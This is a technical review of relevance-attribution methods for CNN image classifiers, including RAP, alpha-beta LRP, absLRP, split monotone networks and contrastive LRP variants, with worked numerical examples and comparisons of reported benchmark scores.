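Keeping the signs helps distinguish the maps for different classes, but it makes each map harder to read. Positive and negative pixels often lie side by side all over the same object. A positive pixel supposedly supported the class, but the meaning of a negative one is much less clear. The natural reading is that it counted against the class. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) takes this view of the alpha-beta rule, describing beta as the setting for how much inhibition enters the redistribution. Nam and colleagues proposed that a negative score should instead mean that a pixel had little influence, and built Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP) around that idea.

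### How large contributions cancel

Suppose three inputs, $x_1=8$, $x_2=2$ and $x_3=9$, feed two units. Unit A has weights 1, 1 and −0.5, and unit B has weights −1, 1 and 1. Each unit has relevance 10 to distribute.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions to A | 8 | 2 | −4.5 | 5.5 |
| Contributions to B | −8 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1: relevance from A | 16 | 4 | −10 | 10 |
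| Alpha 2, beta 1: relevance from B | −10 | 3.64 | 16.36 | 10 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1: both | 6 | 7.64 | 6.36 | 20 |
| Plain proportion: relevance from A | 14.5 | 3.6 | −8.2 | 10 |
| Plain proportion: relevance from B | −26.7 | 6.7 | 30 | 10 |
| Plain proportion: both | −12.1 | 10.3 | 21.8 | 20 |

The alpha-beta rule ranks the weakest input, $x_2$, first. The strong inputs $x_1$ and $x_3$ each support one unit and oppose the other, so most of their relevance cancels, while $x_2$ supports both units and none of its relevance cancels. Both rules conserve relevance exactly, but the plain proportional rule puts $x_3$ far ahead and $x_1$ well below zero.

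Nam and colleagues regard this kind of cancellation as a defect, because an input like $x_1$ plays a major role in the activations above it and should therefore have high relevance. They also showed the cancellation in a whole network, using a photograph of a dog. They propagated relevance once through only the positive contributions and once through only the negative ones, and both maps highlighted the same parts of the dog. The combined map kept only scattered spots where one outweighed the other. *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation* (Nam and Lee, 2022) reports the same result for a picture of a dog and a cat. The activations dominate both passes, so the choice between positive and negative weights hardly affects where the relevance goes.

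But whether the ranking in the example is wrong depends on what relevance should measure. Suppose A and B feed the score through fixed positive weights, chosen so that each adds 10 to a score of 20. We set each input to zero in turn and rerun the network. Without $x_1$ the score rises to 36.7, without $x_2$ it falls to 9.7, and without $x_3$ it falls only to 18.2, because B drops below zero and its ReLU outputs zero instead, which limits the loss. By this test $x_2$ really is the most important supporter, even though it is the weakest input.

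The alpha-beta rule gets that order right partly by luck, since it also assigns $x_1$ a relevance of +6 even though removing $x_1$ would raise the score by 16.7. Plain proportion gets the sign of $x_1$ right and is exact for $x_2$, but it greatly overstates $x_3$ because it assumes that no ReLU would switch on or off.

The alpha-beta rule normalises negative contributions separately, so beta fixes how much negative relevance a unit distributes, however little inhibition there was. For example, a unit with contributions of +10 and −0.01 has an activation of 9.99. If its relevance is also 9.99, alpha 2 and beta 1 assign 19.98 to the supporting input and −9.99 to the other, which barely changed the activation. Distributing relevance in proportion to the contributions would assign 10 and −0.01. Much of the cancellation in alpha-beta maps therefore comes from the normalisation rather than the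 network.

### RAP step by step

RAP begins at the last layer with absolute influence normalisation. It computes each neuron's signed contribution $R_i$ to the target logit, with an adjustment for the bias, and then replaces it by

$$R'_i=|R_i|\,\frac{\sum_{i'}R_{i'}}{\sum_{i'}|R_{i'}|}.$$

The total stays the same, but if the logit is positive, every neuron now has positive relevance in proportion to the absolute size of its contribution. For example, contributions of 6, 2 and −6 become 0.86, 0.29 and 0.86.

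In the layers below, each unit passes its full relevance $R_j$ to its inputs through their positive contributions, as in the z+ rule. It then passes an extra amount $\nu_j$ through the negative contributions:

$$\bar R_i=\sum_j\left(\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^+}R_j+\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^-}\nu_j\right),\qquad \nu_j=R_j\,\frac{\sum_i|z_{ij}^-|}{\sum_i|z_{ij}|}.$$

Both fractions are positive, so an input that strongly inhibits a unit gains relevance from it. In the example, $\nu$ is 3.10 for A and 4.21 for B. The three inputs receive 12.21, 3.82 and 11.29, which add up to 27.31, 7.31 too much.

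RAP restores the total by dividing the excess by the number of active neurons and subtracting the result from each neuron's relevance. Here it subtracts 2.44 from each, leaving 9.77, 1.38 and 8.85. The weakest input now ranks last, as Nam and colleagues wanted.

The shift also produces negative scores. If $x_2$ were 1 instead of 2 and everything else stayed the same, the same steps would give 10.74, −0.48 and 9.74. Yet $x_2$ has a positive weight to both units, and removing it would take away 7.2 of the 20 points. Its score is negative only because the other two inputs are much larger. The backward pass then propagates this negative relevance to the weak neuron's own inputs in the next layer down. The pass ends with the z-beta rule at the pixels.

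### How RAP performed

Nam and colleagues tested RAP on 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, and on 4,276 ImageNet and 1,449 Pascal VOC images with segmentation masks. One measure was the outside-inside ratio, which in its original form divides the average positive relevance outside an object's bounding box by the average inside. In their extended version, negative relevance also raises the score if it is inside the box and lowers it if it is outside. Lower scores are better, and on VGG-16 RAP scored 0.252, compared with 0.616 for the alpha-beta rule with alpha 2 and beta 1.

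That version of the ratio assumes that negative relevance means unimportance. If it instead means evidence against the class, some of it may belong on the object, for instance where a dog's ears look like a cat's. Counting only positive relevance avoids this assumption, and RAP's lead then shrinks. RAP scored 0.341 (lower is better), against 0.427 for Guided Backprop, 0.474 for the z+ rule and 0.524 for alpha 2, beta 1.

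For segmentation, Nam and colleagues turned each map into a mask by keeping the pixels above a threshold, which was zero for signed maps and the mean for positive ones. They compared the masks with the true outlines using mean intersection over union (mIoU), where each score is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. On ImageNet with VGG-16, RAP reached 62.23%, the z+ rule 55.78% and the alpha 2, beta 1 rule 50.86%. RAP did about as well as DeepSaliency (62.12%), a system trained specifically to find objects. Nam and colleagues say that other thresholds gave similar results, so the zero point created by the shift does not explain RAP's lead. These results are good evidence that RAP finds objects, but weaker evidence that it shows what the classifier used, since the classifier may have needed only part of an object, such as a dog's face.

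The last test set the least relevant pixels to zero, 100 at a time up to 4,000, and recorded the accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed under RAP but fell quickly under the other signed methods. This confirms that RAP's negative pixels are unimportant, as intended. It is only weak evidence against the other methods, because under their rules a pixel with strongly negative relevance is supposed to matter.

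The advantage also seems to depend on how the pixels are removed. Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues used ROAD, a removal test that replaces pixels with a blend of their neighbours instead of zeros, in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2024). When they removed the least relevant pixels first on VGG-16, RAP scored 0.770, compared with 0.776 for the alpha-2, beta-1 rule and 0.762 for the z+ rule (higher is better). On ResNet-50, RAP scored lowest of the eleven methods compared, though Nam and colleagues got good results with it on that network, and the difference may lie in the implementation.

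One likely reason for the gap is that scattered changes to an image disturb a network more than changes to one compact area, as Nam and Lee observed. They erased 4,000 pixels from a photograph of a guenon, a kind of monkey. The prediction stayed the same when they erased RAP's top-ranked pixels, which clustered on the face, but changed when they erased LRP's top pixels or random ones. RAP's negative pixels lie mostly in the background, while those of the alpha-beta rule are scattered over the object, so zeroing the alpha-beta rule's pixels would do more harm whatever their negative relevance meant.

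### Why RAP's maps ignore the class

Nam and Lee excluded RAP, along with LRP, from their 2022 pointing game evaluation because its maps were class-agnostic. Woo-Jeoung Nam, the first author of that paper, was also the first author of the paper that introduced RAP, so he was acknowledging a limitation of his own method.

The absolute value in RAP's first step can by itself make the maps for two classes identical. Suppose three neurons contribute 6, 2 and −6 to the dog logit and −6, 2 and 6 to the cat logit. The first and third neurons each support one class and oppose the other. After RAP takes absolute values and normalises them, both classes start from 0.86, 0.29 and 0.86. The rest of the pass depends only on these numbers and the network's activations and weights, so the two maps are identical. Real classes are seldom so symmetrical, but whenever a neuron supports one class and opposes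 another, the absolute value removes that distinction.

The uniform shift seems to contribute much less to the problem. Nam and Lee's later method starts from signed, class-specific gradients and keeps a form of the shift, which relative sectional propagation (RSP) also reuses. Adding the shift to the later method's basic rule raised its pointing-game score on VGG-16 from 83.9% to 87.2%, and from 69.6% to 73.2% on images chosen for their difficulty. So pushing weak neurons below zero can sharpen a map that already targets the right class, but it can't distinguish a competing class from the background, because both end up negative.

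Nam and Lee also point out that the whole map can flip sign when the target's logit is negative, which fits neither reading. For example, a class's logit of −3 might consist of contributions of +2 from one neuron and −5 from another. Plain proportion correctly returns +2 and −5. The alpha-beta rule with alpha 2 and beta 1 returns −6 and +3, so the neuron that supported the class looks like evidence against it. The z+ rule returns −3 and 0. This matters when explaining a class that the network did not predict, because such classes often have negative logits.

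### When cancellation is the right answer

The case for signed sums is strongest when relevance is meant to explain the class score. If an input adds 5 points through one path and subtracts 5 through another, removing the input leaves the score unchanged as long as no ReLU switches, so a relevance of zero is correct. Nam and colleagues start from the premise that an input with a major role in the layer above should have high relevance, but this measures the input's influence on that layer rather than on the class score.

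Signed sums also handle double negatives correctly. If a patch of fur suppresses a neuron that would have lowered the dog score, the patch supports "dog" even though it acts through a negative weight. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) makes this precise by recasting the alpha-beta rule as a game. It adds a second player to the random walk behind the z+ rule, and each step through a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. An input's relevance is the difference between the weighted share of walks that reach it on the first player's turn and the share that reach it on the opponent's, multiplied by the score. A negative value therefore means that walks with an odd number of negative steps outweigh those with an even number. The derivation also gives the full alpha-beta rule a formal basis, which deep Taylor decomposition had supplied only for the z+ case. Because it reproduces the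 same rule, the oddity with tiny inhibitory inputs remains.

The objection to a net score is that it hides the contributions behind it. An input with contributions of +100 and −100 gets the same zero as an input that the network never used. This is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know what the network relied on. Cancellation can also make a map fragile, since a small change in one path can leave a large remainder. *Playing the Network Backward* offers some evidence that adding the contributions together loses information. It measured the distance between two whole distributions of walks, and this distance separated a trained network from partly randomised copies even where the pixel maps stayed similar.

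Both sides have a point, but the objection to letting positive and negative contributions cancel doesn't justify RAP, which also drops the sign at the top of the network, where it indicates which class a neuron favours. A better remedy would report support for the class and opposition to it separately.

### Relative absolute magnitude LRP

Vukadin and colleagues accepted Nam and colleagues' complaint about conflicting relevance but objected to the shift, which they called arbitrary. Their own rule, absLRP, gives relevance only to positive contributions and divides by the size of the unit's net sum:

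$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{(x_iw_{ij})^+}{\left|\sum_{i'}x_{i'}w_{i'j}\right|+\varepsilon}\,R_j.$$

The example that motivates absLRP has two inputs, both equal to 1, and two hidden units whose outputs add up to the score. One unit computes $2x_1-x_2$ and the other $-5x_1+6x_2$, so each outputs 1. The z+ rule gives each input half of the relevance, even though $x_2$ contributes 6 to the second unit and $x_1$ contributes only 2 to the first. absLRP gives $x_1$ 25% and $x_2$ 75%.

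Those shares match what each input would do alone, since $x_1$ by itself yields a score of 2 and $x_2$ by itself yields 6. They don't match each input's effect when both are present, since removing $x_2$ then leaves the score at 2 and removing $x_1$ raises it to 6. So absLRP measures an input's unopposed support, which is reasonable to want but differs from the input's actual effect on the score.

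Dividing by a net sum looks risky because the sum can be close to zero, although the epsilon term limits the damage. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) trace the main drawback of existing methods to small denominators, not cancellation. They avoid the division everywhere except at ResNet's skip connections, but their method then satisfies conservation only up to a multiplicative factor.

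In a plain ReLU network, the small sums that absLRP divides by cancel out, because the relevance arriving at those neurons is small too. With $c_j=R_j/|z_j|$ and a negligible epsilon, the rule for an active hidden neuron becomes $c_i=\sum_j w_{ij}^+c_j$, so absLRP reduces to gradient times input with the negative weights deleted from the backward pass. The rule can't separate classes well by itself, because it again multiplies by non-negative matrices. Vukadin and colleagues get their class discrimination mostly from the start of the pass, where they set the target class to 1 and every other class to a small negative value.

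They evaluated the method with a score of their own, Global Attribution Evaluation, which multiplies two parts. Local consistency masks an image in ten steps, choosing the pixels by gradient times input. It checks whether the map changes as the output does and whether the relevance falls on the influential pixels. Contrastiveness places the image in a two-by-two mosaic with three others and measures how much of the relevance falls in the target's quadrant. These are the averages for VGG-16 on ImageNet:

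| Method | Local consistency | Contrastiveness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| z+ rule | 0.318 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1 | 0.307 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| RAP | 0.383 | 0.202 | 0.097 |
| Contrastive LRP | 0.300 | 0.407 | 0.120 |
| Contrastive RAP | 0.106 | 0.542 | 0.053 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.281 | 0.665 | 0.207 |
| absLRP | 0.396 | 0.676 | 0.272 |

RAP's contrastiveness score of 0.202 seems to contradict its authors' verdict, but it probably doesn't. The measure sets negative results to zero, so a map that put all its relevance in one quadrant regardless of the target would be right a quarter of the time and average about 0.25. RAP's maps are concentrated, but not on the target. On the Focus test, a similar mosaic measure that doesn't set negative results to zero, RAP scored 0.482, where chance is 0.5.

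The comparison with the z+ rule is not quite fair, because the z+ rule lacks the contrastive start. Contrastive LRP has one, and absLRP clearly beats it on VGG-16. On ResNet-50 the two methods scored 0.272 and 0.283, a difference that was not statistically significant. On ViT-Base, a vision transformer, absLRP had the best combined score, though only 0.075, and several Grad-CAM variants beat it on contrastiveness, the best by 0.821 to 0.564. The lead of absLRP was much smaller on the conventional tests than on the new one, which Vukadin and colleagues attribute to weaknesses in the conventional tests. Their score uses only the positive part of each map, so it can't help decide what negative relevance means.

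### Splitting the network into two

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, keep support and opposition apart throughout the forward pass. They rewrite a trained ReLU network $f$ as $g-h$, where $g$ and $h$ are networks with no negative weights. Both are therefore monotone, meaning that their outputs never fall when an input rises, and both are also convex. This makes $g-h$ a difference-of-convex decomposition. It rests on the identity

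$$\max(0,a-b)=\max(a,b)-b.$$

Each neuron gets two values, $a^+$ and $a^-$, whose difference is the original activation. With the weights split into $W^+$ and $W^-$, both non-negative, the next layer computes

$$z^+=W^+a^++W^-a^-,\qquad z^-=W^-a^++W^+a^-,$$

and then sets $a^+=\max(z^+,z^-)$ and $a^-=z^-$. In the earlier example, unit A becomes the pair 10 and 4.5, and unit B becomes 11 and 8. A neuron with support of 4 and opposition of 7 becomes the pair 7 and 7, so the split network still has a record of it, whereas in the original it would just be off.

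With the output weights from the deletion test, $g$ is 54.8 and $h$ is 34.8, which gives back the score of 20. Dividing each among the inputs in proportion gives:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, from $g$ | 14.5 | 10.3 | 30 | 54.8 |
| Opposition, from $h$ | 26.7 | 0 | 8.2 | 34.8 |
| Support minus opposition | −12.1 | 10.3 | 21.8 | 20 |

The bottom row is the plain-proportion result, and the support row is what absLRP would assign. The two methods differ only in whether they subtract the middle row. The input $x_1$ contributes heavily both for and against the class, so it is neither unimportant nor purely evidence against it.

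In a deep network the two streams grow very large because nothing cancels until the output. Zimmermann and Loho keep the activations in range by rescaling them and shifting both streams equally. In the backward pass they subtract part of the gradient, controlled by a parameter between 0 and 0.5. At 0 the result is the pure gradient of the split network, and at 0.5 it is a multiple of the original network's gradient. Besides preventing overflow, the subtraction improved SplitGrad, a map made from these gradients alone. Its pointing-game score on VGG-16 was 0.401 at 0, 0.956 at 0.35 and 0.898 at 0.5, compared with 0.458 for a random map. The convergence theorem would predict poor results at 0, where the gradient is a product of non-negative matrices. Subtracting part of the gradient restores some of the cancellation that useful maps need.

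They built two more methods on the split. SplitCAM follows the existing method LayerCAM and multiplies activations by the adjusted gradients at a chosen layer. SplitLRP runs the plain-proportion rule through the doubled network from the output of $g$. They chose layers and settings on 50 ImageNet images and tested on 566 others. Pixel flipping removes the top-ranked pixels first and measures how far the logit falls over the first 20% of the image. The table below includes pixel-flipping results. Both of its columns are for VGG-16, and higher is better in each.

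| Method | Pointing game | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, layer 26 | 0.938 | 1.590 |
| SplitCAM, layer 14 | 0.836 | 2.404 |
| SplitLRP, layer 26 | 0.871 | 1.473 |
| LRP with the gamma rule, at the input | 0.680 | 1.918 |
| LayerCAM, layer 14 | 0.798 | 2.474 |
| Guided Backprop, layer 5 | 0.887 | 2.091 |
| Random map | 0.458 | 1.585 |

Zimmermann and Loho claim state-of-the-art results in every category of test, but no single setting of their method is state-of-the-art in all of them. The version of SplitCAM that wins the pointing game does no better than a random map at pixel flipping, and SplitLRP does slightly worse than random. Random maps have an advantage in pixel flipping because the pixels they flip are scattered across the image, but LRP with the gamma rule still beats them comfortably. On ResNet18, SplitCAM scored 0.972 in the pointing game to LayerCAM's 0.971, and SplitLRP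 scored 0.587 to the gamma rule's 0.852. None of the tests compared maps for two classes on the same image, so they don't show whether the split improves class discrimination.

A smaller experiment is more informative about negative evidence. Zimmermann and Loho trained networks on handwritten digits directly as a difference of two convex networks, and gave $h$ the image with black and white swapped. The gradient of $g$ then highlighted strokes present in the digit, and the gradient of $h$ highlighted missing strokes. Swapping the colours makes this split more likely, and digits are far simpler than photographs. Still, the missing strokes are evidence that RAP's interpretation cannot account for, because even a blank patch of the image can count for or against a digit.

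## Subtracting the evidence for other classes

Zimmermann and Loho's split network separates support from opposition within one class's logit, whereas contrastive propagation compares classes. Contrastive methods propagate relevance from the target class and a second signal that represents the competing classes, then subtract the second map from the first. They differ mainly in how much relevance they give each output at the start of the backward pass. Relative sectional propagation also uses contrast, with the competing classes termed "hostile".

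### A class and its negation

The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop makes no use of the other classes' weights. For each output unit, Zhang and colleagues construct a dual unit with the same weights and the opposite signs, so "elephant" gets a dual that means "non-elephant". The backward pass from "elephant" goes through the positive weights of the last layer, and the pass from its dual goes through the weights that were negative. Let $P_0$ be the starting distribution over the outputs, $P_1$ and $\bar P_1$ the last layer's shares for the real and dual units, and $P_2, P_3,\dots$ the shares in the layers below. The contrastive map is

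$$C-\bar C=P_0\,(P_1-\bar P_1)\,P_2\cdots P_{n-1}.$$

Everything below the last layer is the same for both maps, so one backward pass is enough. The method subtracts the two sets of shares at the last hidden layer, propagates the difference downward, and sets negative results to zero at the end.

A neuron in the last hidden layer has a single weight to "elephant", either positive or negative, so nothing cancels at that level. Cancellation happens in earlier layers, where the same inputs feed both neurons that support "elephant" and neurons that oppose it.

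This is the alpha-beta rule with alpha and beta both 1 in the last layer, and the z+ rule below it. Like alpha-beta, it fixes the total share of the negative contributions regardless of their size. If the dog logit in the three-neuron network had an extra term of $-0.5\,h_3$, the neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ would together add 12 points and $h_3$ would take away 1, but the contrastive shares would be 83%, 17% and −100%.

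In the current network, the dog class has no negative weights, so its dual unit has nothing to distribute (Zhang and colleagues set the shares to zero in this case). The contrastive map is therefore the same as the ordinary map, with 83% on $h_1$ and 17% on $h_2$. The neuron $h_3$ is good evidence for "cat", but it does not affect the map because the method does not use the cat class's weights.

### CLRP and SGLRP

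*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* introduced two forms of contrastive LRP (CLRP). CLRP1 divides relevance equal to the target's logit evenly among the competing classes. CLRP2 uses the dual unit again and starts it with as much relevance as the target. Both forms subtract the resulting map from the target's map and set negative values to zero.

Gu and colleagues saw an advantage in subtracting LRP maps rather than other kinds. Two maps must be on the same scale before they can be subtracted, and dividing each by its highest value makes the result depend on what may be one noisy pixel. LRP conserves relevance, so two maps that start with equal totals are already on the same scale.

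Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, objected to CLRP1's even division. They drew a small network in which one hidden neuron strongly supports the target but also feeds two other outputs. The equal penalties from those two outputs wipe out the neuron's relevance, and the map ends up highlighting the wrong input. Their own method, SGLRP, starts each output at the derivative of the target's probability with respect to that output's logit:

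$$R_t=p_t(1-p_t),\qquad R_s=-p_t\,p_s\quad\text{for } s\neq t.$$

The total is again zero, but a competing class now loses relevance in proportion to its probability.

The following table shows the dog map computed from these starting values with the z+ rule, before any clipping. The SGLRP values are rescaled so that dog starts at 12.

| Method | Start: dog | Start: cat | Start: car | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
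|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 12 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Dog minus cat | 12 | −11 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| CLRP1 | 12 | −6 | −6 | −0.91 | 2 | −1.09 |
| SGLRP | 12 | −11.999 | −0.001 | 0.18 | 2 | −2.18 |

The plain difference gives the exact contributions to the margin between dog and cat. CLRP1 makes $h_1$ negative, which is hard to defend, since $h_1$ favours dog over cat by 1 point and over car by 8. This happens because CLRP1 penalises the absent car as heavily as the cat and assigns all 6 points of the car's penalty to $h_1$, even though the car's logit is only 2.

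Equal weights alone would not have produced this result. The mean contrast that Wang and Wang describe also weights the competing classes equally, but it starts each one from its own logit and subtracts the average of their maps, which gives 4.5, 2 and −1.

SGLRP gets rid of the car problem, because the car's probability is nearly zero. It still gives the cat 12 points of negative relevance instead of 11, and the extra point pushes $h_1$ down from 1 to 0.18. Wang and Wang complain that SGLRP uses the softmax gradient only as a starting value, without enough justification, and the example supports them. Their own weighted contrast subtracts each competing class's whole map, scaled by a softmax over the competing classes:

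$$R_i^{\text{weighted}}=R_i^t-\sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s R_i^s,\qquad \alpha_s=\frac{e^{y_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{y_k}}.$$

Here it gives 1, 2 and −2 to two decimal places.

### Why equal totals help further down

Although the plain difference is exact, the totals are forced to match because of how the z+ rule converges. After enough layers, the rule leaves only a common map multiplied by the starting total. The plain difference has a total of 1, so in a very deep network it would drift back toward the common map, which the subtraction should have removed. With a total of zero, the common map drops out and only the class-specific remainder is left.

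The remainder shrinks quickly. One layer further down, with the shares used earlier, the dog map alone assigns 7, 2.8 and 2.2 to $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. The plain difference gives 0.6, 0.8 and −0.4, and SGLRP gives 0.02, 0.62 and −0.64. Both contrasts move the peak from $a_1$ to $a_2$, but after this one step SGLRP retains only 0.64 of the original 12 points as positive relevance.

This also helps explain why CLRP1 works on ImageNet at all. It spreads the penalty over 999 competing classes, so the target's closest rival gets only about 0.1% of it. But the z+ maps of all the classes are nearly alike, so the average of 999 of them is a good estimate of what they have in common, though a poor estimate of a close rival's map. ImageNet has about 60 kinds of bird, and Iwana and colleagues noticed that CLRP struggled with targets such as "water ouzel", where SGLRP did better. Gu and colleagues had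 admitted that CLRP's maps for similar classes remain similar.

### How CLRP and SGLRP performed

Gu and colleagues tested CLRP on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they made a map for the true class and replaced the nine-by-nine patch of the image around the map's highest point with the dataset's average values at that position. They then measured how far the activation of the class's output neuron fell, with a bigger drop counting as better.

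| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.0766 | 0.0809 |
| Gradient | 0.1716 | 0.3760 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.1843 | 0.4480 |
| LRP | 0.1624 | 0.3713 |
| CLRP1 | 0.2093 | 0.3844 |
| CLRP2 | 0.2030 | 0.3913 |

Both forms of CLRP scored higher than LRP on both networks, by more than a quarter on AlexNet for CLRP1 but by only 4% to 5% on VGG16. Guided Backprop scored highest on VGG16 but lower than CLRP on AlexNet. Gu and colleagues present this as a test of class discrimination, but Guided Backprop's result makes that doubtful, because its maps hardly change with the class. When a photograph has one main object, a method can do well without distinguishing between classes. The test also uses only the highest point of each map. CLRP also did better than LRP in the pointing game.

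An experiment on hidden neurons gives more evidence of what contrast adds. Gu and colleagues took a photograph that VGG16 classified as a toyshop and explained eight active neurons in the first fully connected layer. LRP produced almost the same map for all eight. CLRP2 highlighted a lion for one, a gorilla for another, and the eye of a toy elephant for a third, though it gave two neurons nearly the same map, of a tiger. When they masked the patch CLRP2 picked for one neuron, that neuron's activation usually fell the most. The experiment used only one photograph, but the neurons receive the same image and respond to different things in it, so it tests whether a method can tell them apart.

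Iwana and colleagues dealt with the one-object problem by testing the second most probable class. In a picture of a spider web, this might be the spider. They used VGG16, masked patches from one to nine pixels wide around each map's highest point, and recorded the second class's probability. Masking the peak of the SGLRP map caused the largest drop at every patch size. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, did worse than CLRP. Masking the peak of the LRP map raised the second class's probability, as did masking a random patch, presumably because those patches tended to fall on the main object.

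When the target was the true class, SGLRP still beat LRP and CLRP at every patch size, but Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better than SGLRP with patches of five pixels or more. So the second-class test separates class discrimination from finding the main object. It also suits SGLRP, which starts from the same probability the test measures.

SGLRP and CLRP both did poorly on images that the target fills completely. They also did poorly on images in which the target is a minor part, such as the chocolate sauce on a dessert, where the competing classes overwhelm it. On InceptionV3, all the LRP-based maps were very sparse.

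Gu and colleagues found that CLRP's maps always differed between classes but did not always make sense. They suspected that the maps failed to make sense because of incomplete learning, biased training data, and VGG16 not having learned to assign several labels to one image.

### Missing evidence and stray scores

The main drawback of contrast is that it can hide features the target class shares with its competitors. In the small network, the shared neuron $h_1$ supplied 10 of dog's 12 points, but after clipping, CLRP1 gives it nothing and SGLRP gives it 8% of the remaining relevance. A user would wrongly conclude that the dog logit came almost entirely from $h_2$, which supplied 2 points. Similarly, if a network recognises both huskies and wolves by the snow around them, a contrastive map can remove the snow, and a user looking for this sort of fault would miss it.

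The contrastive map can be more faithful, though, when the question is about the probability. In an example from Wang and Wang, a network mistook a black-footed albatross for a northern fulmar, giving "albatross" a probability of 0.221 and "fulmar" 0.731. When they blurred the pixels that counted against "albatross" in each map, the albatross probability fell to 0.013 with ordinary Grad-CAM and rose to 0.835 with weighted contrast.

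They repeated this kind of test on five collections of closely related classes, using images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. The score was one class's share of the combined probability of the top two. On the bird photographs, the second class started with a score of 0.290. Keeping only its positive regions raised the score to 0.406 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.776 with weighted contrast. Keeping only its negative regions should have lowered the score, but it rose to 0.418 with ordinary Grad-CAM and fell to 0.137 only with weighted contrast.

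Eriksson and colleagues got similar numbers when they repeated the experiment and changed the same number of pixels for both methods, so the original result was not simply due to a difference in area. They could not reproduce the look of the published heatmaps, as their own had much larger negative regions. They also found errors in the published equations for a different experiment.

A second cost is that contrast can create positive scores where there is no real support. Zhang and colleagues point out that their contrastive map always has some positive part unless the two maps are identical. They mention this as an advantage, but it means that a class with nothing in its favour still gets a highlighted region. Take "car" as the target in the small network:

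| Method | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car minus dog | −8 | −2 | 0 |
| CLRP1 | 0.35 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| SGLRP, with car starting at 2 | 0.34 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

The neuron $h_1$ supports car less than it supports either animal, so a higher $h_1$ makes "car" less likely. Yet it is the only neuron with a positive score under CLRP1 and SGLRP. All of the relevance for car goes to $h_1$, while a little of the relevance for dog and for cat goes to a separate neuron for each. When the total relevance is the same for each class, $h_1$ therefore gets slightly more relevance for car than for either animal, which makes its score positive.

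On real images, the same effect could put stray scores in the background. Sixt and colleagues' z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" differed only by thousandths, so subtracting one from the other and rescaling the result would magnify those differences several hundred times. Any patch of wall that received a slightly larger share for the cat would then show up. It is less clear how often this happens. Iwana and colleagues saw less background noise in SGLRP's maps than in CLRP's, which suggests that the choice of penalty matters. However, they judged this by eye from example pictures, where plain LRP also highlighted a good deal of background.

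### A function added to every logit

There is a more basic argument for contrast. Wang and Wang's example of raising one feature's weight for every class is a special case of it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider a classifier with logits $y_s(x)$ and add the same function $g(x)$ to all of them:

$$\tilde y_s(x)=y_s(x)+g(x),\qquad \tilde p_s=p_s,\qquad \nabla\tilde y_t=\nabla y_t+\nabla g.$$

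The softmax cancels $g$, so the training loss stays the same too. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g$, and $g$ can be anything, so two classifiers can predict identical probabilities and have completely different logit gradient maps.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed this on a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top-left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The change did not affect the probabilities or the Grad-CAM maps computed from them.

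The corner has no effect on this network's classification, whereas in a network that relied on a watermark there, a bright corner would correctly expose a fault. Lerma and Lucas also note that further training would not remove the addition, since the loss does not depend on it. In an earlier paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), they write that this could happen without tampering if two training runs produce models with the same outputs but different logit gradients.

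Contrasting gradients removes $g$ as long as the coefficients add up to zero. If class $s$ has coefficient $c_s$, then

$$\sum_s c_s\nabla\tilde y_s=\sum_s c_s\nabla y_s+\Big(\sum_s c_s\Big)\nabla g,$$

and the last term vanishes. Weighted contrast has a coefficient of 1 for the target and a total of −1 for the rest, so it qualifies. It is also the gradient of the probability in another form, because $p_s=(1-p_t)\,\alpha_s$ and therefore

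$$\nabla p_t=p_t(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla y_t-\sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\nabla y_s\Big).$$

The factor in front only changes the brightness of the map. A user can get the weighted contrast with one backward pass by starting from the probability instead of the logit.

Adding $g$ to every logit can change the attributions from CLRP and SGLRP, even though their starting values also add up to zero. This is because the z+ rule divides each class's relevance by that class's own total, and $g$ changes those totals by different proportions. Suppose we add $5h_3$ to all three logits of the small network. The logits become 22, 21 and 12, and the probabilities stay the same.

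| Dog map | Before: $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ | After: $h_1$, $h_2$, $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 10, 2, 0 | 10, 2, 10 |
| Dog minus cat | 1, 2, −2 | 1, 2, −2 |
| CLRP1 | −0.91, 2, −1.09 | 3.45, 2, −5.45 |
| SGLRP, scaled to the dog logit | 0.18, 2, −2.18 | 0.57, 2, −2.57 |

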